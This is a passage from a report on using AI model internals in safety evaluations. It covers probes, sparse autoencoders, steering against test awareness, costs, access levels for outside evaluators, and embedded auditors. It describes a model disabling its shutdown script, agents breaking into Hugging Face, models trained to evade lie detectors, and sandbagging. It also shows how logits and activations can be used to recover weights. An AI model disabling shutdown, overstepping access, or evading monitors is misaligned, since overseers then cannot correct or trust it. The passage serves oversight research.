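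The features a safety evaluator cares about, such as one for hiding evidence from a grader, are probably among the rarer ones. Two teams could therefore screen the same transcripts with equally good SAEs and flag different transcripts, because only one SAE had learned the relevant feature. Broader groups of related features may be more consistent across SAEs, and a tester could combine SAEs trained with several seeds, though this would take several times the compute. A steering vector made by subtracting average activations doesn't have this problem, since the same prompts and layer always give the same vector.

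A feature with a sensible label can still miss obvious cases. Barez and colleagues describe "absorption", in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words starting with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" is active instead. Similarly, a feature for deception could stay inactive on a kind of deception that has its own feature. Researchers can detect absorption by training a probe for the same concept and looking for texts on which the probe responds but the feature does not. However, a tester who has that probe may not need the feature.

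A feature can also activate on text that doesn't fit its label. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that a feature researchers had taken to mean "God" could activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no apparent connection. If a "deception" feature were used in a release decision, someone would have to show how often it activates on text that doesn't involve deception.

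### Five dimensions for judging a method

Researchers often judge different tools by incompatible measures. They score SAEs on reconstruction, for instance, and steering vectors on how much behaviour changes, although people use both to steer models. Barez and colleagues add that published results often come from carefully chosen examples and lack comparisons with simpler methods. They propose that researchers test every method on five dimensions:

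| Dimension | What it tests | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the parts that the method calls important really affect the behaviour | Compare the method's importance scores with the effect of changing each part |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the explanation covers | Replace activations with the method's reconstruction and measure how much performance survives |
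| Stability | Whether the result survives changes that should not matter | Repeat with new seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Whether the identified parts are necessary, sufficient and specific | Disable the parts, or everything else, and measure the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | Compare how well people predict the model's behaviour with and without it |

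Causal validity shows how demanding this is. Let M be the model's average score for a behaviour, S the parts that supposedly produce it, and "effect" the change in a score when researchers disable S:

necessity = 1 − (M with S disabled / M normally)

sufficiency = M with only S working normally / M normally

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / sum of the effects on target and control behaviours

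Suppose a model scores 0.8 for flattery, 0.2 with S disabled, and 0.5 with everything except S disabled. Necessity is then 0.75 and sufficiency about 0.63. If disabling S also changes each of two unrelated behaviours by 0.2, specificity is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 0.6. A tester could conclude that S accounts for much of the flattery but not all of it, and that disabling S has side effects. Feng and colleagues found a similar side effect when fixing "test awareness" neurons also weakened refusal.

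Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers first define the model, layers and behaviour, then choose baselines such as random directions and individual neurons, and then vary the seeds and settings. They also recommend reporting results on all five dimensions, including those where the method does badly. This protocol would make selective reporting harder, but it would be expensive, especially the human studies. The results could also depend on the chosen task, since a method that explains factual recall well may fail on reasoning.

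The framework is better suited to assessing claims about how a model works than to assessing detectors used as alarms. A probe for test awareness can be useful even if its direction explains little of the model's behaviour, and a thorough explanation of one mechanism may still not give a tester a false-positive rate for the next model. None of the five dimensions directly measures how often a detector is right about its target property, so evaluators would need to add that measure and a rule for acting on the result.

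### What has improved since 2025

Researchers now test interpretability tools much more thoroughly, using controlled comparisons such as Pando and AI agents that repeat blind audits hundreds of times. Most of this work has lowered estimates of how well the tools perform.

Barez and colleagues list several specialised benchmarks: MIB, which tests whether methods find the causally important parts of a model, AxBench, which tests steering, and SAEBench, which evaluates sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on both reconstruction and practical tasks. SAEBench doesn't produce a single ranking of SAE designs because its results depend on the measure.

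The tools have also changed. Verbalisers can describe what other tools could only mark with a feature number. Developers and academics have released SAEs for several open models, including Google's Gemma 3, so outside researchers don't have to train their own. Barez and colleagues describe training the language model and its SAE together while forcing the features to stay distinct. Each activation then has only one description in terms of features, which could reduce the seed problem. However, this method changes the model, so a developer would have to use it on the version it intends to release. Otherwise, evaluators would be studying a different model from the one people use.

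Most of the evidence on SAE designs comes from Llama and Gemma models, so a developer of a much larger model with a different architecture can't assume that the same error rates apply.

### Cost, time and software

Developers rarely publish what white-box testing costs or how long it takes. The published figures mostly come from research on open models, and they range from under three minutes to fit a correctness probe, at the low end, to about 500 passes through a benchmark for the noise test. The two hours that Anthropic's auditor had in its blind trial don't show how long white-box testing takes, because that was an audit of behaviour and the figure excludes the time spent generating the transcripts.

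Even Google DeepMind's interpretability team found advanced white-box methods resource-intensive on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nanda, Engels and colleagues placed the model in a computer environment where it solved maths problems and would be shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers first read its chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. They stopped there because these simpler methods had answered their question.

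Tools also do not carry over between models. What an activation means depends on the model's weights, so a direction that separates tests from ordinary use in Llama means nothing in Claude. Further training can also change what a direction does. Anthropic found that the effect of steering along the same feature changed during the training of Mythos Preview. To test the final model, a developer has to check its probes on that version, and retrain them if necessary, between the end of training and the release. SAEs and verbalisers take much more computation to rebuild than probes, and their users need time to learn which readings to trust.

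Storing activations becomes a problem in long agent runs. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each layer's activation for a token is a list of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, saving them all takes about 1.3 megabytes per token. A run of a million tokens would take about 1.3 terabytes, compared with a few megabytes for the text. A tester can avoid this by running a probe while the model works and saving only the scores, but then has to choose the probe in advance. The tester could also save the text and recreate the activations later by running it through the same model again, but this takes more computation.

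Neither shortcut works for steering, because steering changes what the model does next. Every vector, strength and control requires a new run. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested 14 directions and ten random features. Running each of these once on 100 prompts takes 2,400 runs, plus the unsteered ones. This is manageable for short scenarios, but it would multiply the compute needed for tests in which an agent works for hours.

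Most evaluation software exchanges only text with the model, through the same kind of interface as any other user, so a test can't request the output of layer 40 or add a vector there. Software designed to run large models quickly also usually discards activations once the next layer has used them. Someone therefore has to modify the program that runs the model, often across many chips, and make sure the modification doesn't change the model's answers.

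Few people can do this work. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, said mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of an overview of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on reverse-engineering models. Many of them do basic research and would not be available to test a new model at short notice. Probes need the fewest specialists, which is another reason to expect them to become standard first.

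### Why training on a signal spoils it as a test

Developers may be tempted to use a good detector in training, by penalising a model whenever the detector gives a high score. The model can then avoid the penalty either by stopping the behaviour the detector is meant to detect or by continuing it in a way the detector no longer detects, and training rewards both equally.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers, and a model lies more often when their sum is larger. A probe reads only the first number, because that number was higher in all the examples of lying in the probe's training data. The model starts at (3, 1), so its probe score is 3 and the sum is 4. Training that penalises the probe score could move the model to (1, 1), which lowers the score to 1 and makes lying rarer. It could also move the model to (0, 4), which lowers the score to 0 but leaves lying as common as before. If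 lying also helps the model earn rewards on its tasks, training will favour (0, 4), which avoids the penalty and keeps the rewards.

After a model has been trained to evade a lie detector, a low score from that detector no longer distinguishes an honest model from one that lies undetected. A probe trained on fresh examples might detect those lies, if the testers can still collect good labels. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, notes that lie detectors have difficulty with models trained to evade them.

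Developers can weaken a test without training on its score. Suppose a detector misses 20% of deceptive models and a developer trains ten deceptive versions of a model. If the misses are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one version passes (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A developer that keeps retraining until a version passes, and then releases that version, has mostly selected for a model whose deception the detector misses.

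Behavioural tests lose value in the same way, but the problem is more serious for white-box tests because their appeal depends on the internal signal being harder to train away than the output. Apollo's argument for reading activations relies on this assumption, which holds only while developers keep those activations out of training. Using features only to find transcripts for people to read, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is much less likely to weaken the signal, particularly when the developer corrects a fault in the training data instead of adjusting the model until the feature stops activating. As a further safeguard, developers could reserve one detector for the final evaluation. It would work best if it used different examples and layers from the detectors they consult during training, since closely related detectors could fail together.

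Researchers can also overfit to a test when they develop the detector. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception entirely.

### The change in research priorities

These difficulties have influenced what the large laboratories work on. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to what they call pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a safety problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first, including black-box ones. They develop new methods when the standard ones fail. The team aims to drop any direction that shows no promise within two weeks.

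*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The team had mainly aimed to break networks down into understandable components and explain how these interact. Over the previous year, the team had shifted substantially towards work that should help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of bad behaviour.

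The two teams give different reasons. Google DeepMind's team concluded that complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach and that partial understanding had already been useful. Anthropic's update puts more weight on new demand for interpretability. According to Lindsey, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read text may catch less. Investigators of real incidents also need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey wants to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor activations. This is closer to building a standard test than explaining a whole network would be, though his team still does basic science.

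Critics of the change worry about what researchers will stop learning. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that pragmatic projects require the extra work of looking inside a model but compete with black-box methods that don't. The projects that survive are those that beat the baseline, whether or not they improve understanding. One commenter on the DeepMind post doubted that scientists could have foreseen the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, and thought that demanding a clear route to impact would steer researchers away from important discoveries. Nanda, Engels and colleagues concede that this might be true and want part of the field to continue curiosity-driven work. But they think researchers already favour it more than its results justify.

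For evaluations, the best reason to seek a fuller understanding of models is that a detection method such as a probe can fail without warning. If testers know only that a probe worked on past models, they have to hope that the next model represents the property in the same way. If they understood how the model produces the behaviour, they could check whether it still has the mechanism the probe relies on. Hubinger's proposal that developers should have to show they understand their models also depends on some version of the ambitious programme succeeding.

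Recent results give mixed evidence about whether interpretability can become a standard test. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describe the hope of reading a network like a computer program and two obstacles to doing so. First, neurons take part in several unrelated computations. Second, even with a perfect list of features, the weights would contain strong connections between features that never act together on real text, so these connections would appear to have a role that they don't. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the connections went unused over millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues are studying the problem in a single-layer model, which suggests that this approach still has a long way to go.

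Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more optimistic. As thezvi reports in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (apparently a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function. If that holds up, evaluators could inspect neurons directly instead of training an SAE, which would remove the seed problem because a finished model's neurons are fixed.

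Some people at OpenAI called this a historic result, but several interpretability researchers were much less impressed. thezvi considers it important but overhyped, and warns that the figure can't be directly compared with an earlier estimate of 1.7%. Even if we knew the main function of most neurons, we still wouldn't know how billions of connections combine them into a decision to deceive someone. The remaining 10% of neurons could also matter a great deal if a rare behaviour depended on them.

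## Access for outside evaluators

Nearly all the evidence from the internals of frontier models comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic chose the directions it suppressed in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, trained the verbaliser it used on Opus 4.6, and decided which results to publish. Nobody outside the company could repeat the work, because these methods need the model's weights or activations, and companies with closed models keep both on their own servers. Outside testers mostly get text. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought. The developers also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

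Outside evaluators' lack of access to model internals is a problem even if every developer is honest. They can check a steering result on an open model by trying other vectors, layers and strengths, but they can't run the same check on Claude without Anthropic's help.

Results that count against the developer are easier to believe. For example, Anthropic reported that suppressing test awareness increased some misbehaviour, and it withdrew its first account of what Mythos 5 believed during a real attack. A company's finding that steering changed little deserves more caution, since weak steering would produce the same result. Charnock and colleagues add that lasting outside access to one fixed version of a model would prevent developers from reporting only their best runs.

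A less demanding substitute is an attestation, in which the developer formally confirms or denies a specific claim. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. An attestation provides some assurance because a false one would be a lie, but it doesn't show the outside tester whether the internal tests were any good.

### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. Each level combines a depth of access to the model with an amount of information about it:

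| Level | What the tester can do with the model | Examples of what the developer discloses | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the raw chain of thought, a version without refusal training, or safety filters switched off | The system prompt and a list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see token probabilities and some activations, and fine-tune on the tester's own data | Methods and error margins of internal evaluations | Significant jumps in capability |
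| AL3, white-box | Also read and change all activations, use gradients, and fine-tune towards any goal the tester can define | Full internal evaluation reports and transcripts | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Grey-box access (AL2) may be enough for a linear probe, which only reads activations. Steering and the noise test for sandbagging need white-box access (AL3), because steering changes activations and the noise test changes weights.

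Token probabilities alone help evaluators measure how likely a rare output is. Suppose a model would write one particular dangerous instruction once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester with token probabilities can supply the instruction, run the model over it once, and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the chance that the model would write it. This works only for an answer the tester can write down in advance, and a dangerous answer can usually take many forms.

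For detecting sandbagging, the step from AL1 to AL2 probably matters more than the step from AL2 to AL3. Fine-tuning, which needs only AL2, exposed Cedar in the UK AI Security Institute's blind test. The step to AL3 may matter more for evaluation awareness, because suppressing a representation requires changing the activations.

Deep access is of little use without enough time. Charnock and colleagues say that outside evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The external testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A tester could fit and check a probe in that time, but would struggle to train a sparse autoencoder or a verbaliser and establish how reliable it is.

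### What the rules require

The most detailed provisions are in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies that sign it should assess models that pose systemic risks. This account of its appendices relies on a summary by Apollo Research. Under Appendix 3.1, signatories must evaluate their models with high scientific and technical rigour. Under Appendix 3.2, they must use elicitation methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, for example by sandbagging. Under Appendix 3.4, adequate access for in-house evaluators includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits.

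The Code is less clear about external evaluators. It entitles them to "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues criticise it for not specifying what a company has to provide. Such access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. On that reading, state-of-the-art access (AL2) would let an outsider see some activations but not steer the model. Regulators could interpret the Code differently. The Code is more specific about time, setting at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

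Appendix 3.2 is a weak basis for requiring that testers get access to activations. Someone could argue that its demands for rigour and elicitation indirectly create a right to internal access, because a tester who can't see activations can't minimise the risk of deception. But the evidence on sandbagging supports fine-tuning access more than access to activations.

American law seems to offer outside testers even less. Apollo Research names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws whose aims would suffer if nobody could make reliable claims about loss of control, but it cites no provision in either that entitles outside testers to activations, gradients or logits. There is probably no such provision, since Apollo is campaigning for that access and would have good reason to cite one. In the United States, Apollo looks to government purchasing, where the 2026 National Defense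 Authorization Act could be the basis for standard evaluations of AI systems that the government buys for high-stakes uses.

Evaluators have also written a standard, AEF-1 from the AI Evaluator Forum, which requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required therefore depends on the claim under test. An evaluator testing whether a model recognises tests without saying so could reasonably argue that text alone is insufficient, while one measuring programming skill could not.

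### The proposals of Apollo and AVERI

In May 2026, Apollo and AVERI, an auditing organisation, proposed that external evaluators receive at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and intermediate activations. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI launched that January under Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams.

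Apollo Research would make access to activations the default wherever someone can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, even if the model rarely mentions being tested. It also thinks evaluators should assume that evaluation awareness is always present. Together, these positions would make access the default for practically every frontier model.

The second proposal is that if a company uses steering vectors to suppress test awareness in its own evaluations, it should give outside testers an endpoint (an interface for sending prompts to the model) that applies equivalent steering. The tester would send a scenario, and the company's server would apply the vector and return only the model's answer. The tester wouldn't need to see the activations or the vector.

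That protects the company well, but a steered answer is hard to interpret without controls for side effects such as weaker refusal. To be useful, an endpoint would have to offer several steering strengths, some unrelated vectors for comparison, and preferably a version of the vector without its refusal component. Otherwise an outside evaluator could reproduce the company's number but not interpret it.

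Under the third proposal, parity, external evaluators would get the functional equivalent of whatever access a company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works as well. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which seems right because the company has the information. But a company that never looks inside its models wouldn't have to let outsiders look inside them either. The methods in OpenAI's account of how it measures alignment don't read activations, so parity with those methods wouldn't give its assessors access to activations. A company might even decide against adopting a method that reads internals so that it wouldn't have to share it. The minimum list and the default are meant to cover this gap, and they would matter more than parity wherever a developer relies on text.

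### Trade secrets, stolen weights and delay

Developers have real reasons for reluctance. Internal access can reveal how a company built its model, and Charnock and colleagues cite attacks that recover parts of a model from what its interface returns. The simplest one needs only logits. At its last step, a language model computes

logits = W·h

where h is the final activation, a list of d numbers, and W is a table of weights with one row per token in the vocabulary. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns of W. If d were 2, any third list of logits would be a combination of two independent ones the tester already had. By collecting many lists and counting how many are independent, a tester learns d, which is part of the architecture.

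Someone who can also read h can go further. If the columns of H are d independent activations and the columns of L are the matching logits, then

W = L·H⁻¹

which recovers the whole table. In a model like Llama 3.3 70B, with about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 8,192 numbers per activation, this table holds around a billion weights, or 1.5% of the model. That isn't enough to run a copy, but Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients might help someone recover more.

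Outside evaluators could also misuse a model version without safeguards, leak a way around the safety filters, or carry knowledge from one developer to another. A Reuters report, published in The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, described proposals to have company employees watch embedded teams at work and to bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. It also quoted a person familiar with past dealings as saying that a company's most valuable secrets can be the facts needed to judge a model's risk.

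Another objection is delay, which better security doesn't remove. Twenty business days is about four weeks, during which the developer has to assign staff to the evaluators and perhaps hold back a release. If the developer keeps training the model during that time, the evaluators' results may apply to a version nobody uses. This problem is worse for white-box tests, because further training can invalidate a probe or change the effect of a steering vector.

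Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the security and staffing problems with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator does, confidentiality agreements and supervised work on site. The weights can stay on the developer's servers throughout. This protects well against outright theft, but less well against evaluators remembering what they saw.

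### Running an analysis without seeing the weights

An evaluator often doesn't need to see the activations. To run a probe on an activation with 8,192 values, the server could compute the score w·h, where w is the probe's weight vector and h is the activation, and return only that one number per token. But an evaluator who can submit unlimited probes can recover the entire activation by sending 8,192 of them, each with a 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere. The developer therefore has to restrict which analyses evaluators can run and which outputs they receive.

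Confidential computing could enforce such restrictions without either side trusting the other. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. An audit might go as follows:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a program that runs the model, applies a probe, and outputs only an agreed result, such as the number of transcripts above a threshold.
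2. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the test prompts and the probe.
3. The enclave loads the program and produces a signed fingerprint of it. Each side releases its decryption key only if the fingerprint matches the agreed program.
4. The program runs, and only the agreed result leaves the enclave.

The program could also output a fingerprint of the weights, so the auditor could later confirm that a second test used the same model. Because the developer never sees the probe, it can't train the model to evade that particular one.

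Demonstrations so far have been more limited. MINT Research describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute, and AILuminate, a privately administered benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that keeps prompts in reserve so that testers can rotate them. In connection with AILuminate, Google DeepMind researchers wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and expected the guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity and government evaluations. These examples show that an evaluator can keep a test secret from the developer, but none shows an auditor reading a frontier model's activations inside an enclave.

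According to Charnock and colleagues, privacy-preserving tools still have to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations, and secure enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. They also mention zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove it ran an agreed calculation without revealing the private data used in it.

A fixed analysis also suits some tools much better than others. In the sandbagging game, the blue team checked its probe on Oak by telling Oak to sandbag. Inside an enclave, an auditor could run that check only if the agreed program included it. An auditor could plan known checks like this for a probe, but exploring a sparse autoencoder or following up a verbaliser's odd description requires choosing what to look at next after seeing the last result. Putting people inside the company is more practical for that kind of work.

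### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to do this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the finished model seemed insufficient. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the problem had arisen long before there was a final version for outsiders to test. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that outside researchers who investigated afterwards had six days on site in total and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own.

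By mid-October, Anthropic had given outside evaluators more access than OpenAI had. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

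Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remained off limits. Excluding the architecture could greatly limit white-box work, because anyone who works with raw activations quickly learns architectural details such as the number of layers and the length of an activation. METR could still use internal tools that hide such details, for example by requesting probe scores or verbaliser descriptions. It is unclear from the published account whether METR's access includes these tools.

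METR has the highest of three access tiers that Anthropic is developing. The lowest tier is for narrow investigations, and evaluators in it need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in this tier. Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and already had a joint business group with Accenture, although a group of evaluators had argued against other significant commercial ties in an open letter.

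OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. These are the terms for the five arrangements with the most published detail:

| Assessor | Subject | Access to text, records and code | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Roughly that of the risk assessment teams | Architecture excluded; activations unspecified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Code, data, training transcripts with reasoning and rewards, queries to training checkpoints | None named |
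| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Transcripts, monitoring records, sampling from checkpoints | None named |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, transcripts | None named |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal models and systems | Model internals, including during training |

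A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through training. Anyone who has a copy can compute all of its activations. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes Apollo's access as the ability to send queries to checkpoints, which sounds closer to black-box access. OpenAI also promised tools and compute for independent testing, so some of the four may get more access in practice than the published terms describe.

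Critics compared these terms with the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* cautions that its six-week pilot is not employee-level access, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme falls well short of what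 Altman promised.

Apollo's assessment deals most directly with the problems that white-box methods are supposed to solve. One of its four questions is whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. Apollo can use chains of thought to answer this only for reasoning that a model writes down. For the rest, it would need carefully designed behavioural tests or the activations it had asked for in May.

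By December the dispute had become public. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was not providing the access it had agreed to and had narrowed the assessment to part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that this was only the initial access, that Meinke had misrepresented it, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Nightingale expected Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

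Apollo is at least free to publish such a report. OpenAI may redact evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees' statements only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the only assessor whose published terms clearly include access to the model's internals. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* reports that Goodfire's researchers will study internal signals during training to find problems that ordinary monitoring misses. Their findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though some will be published as the work proceeds. OpenAI had reportedly discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Anthropic had invested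 $1 million in it in 2025. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down partly because it saw more value in selling its technology to several developers. Goodfire is a well-qualified contractor, but the developers whose models it examines are also its customers.
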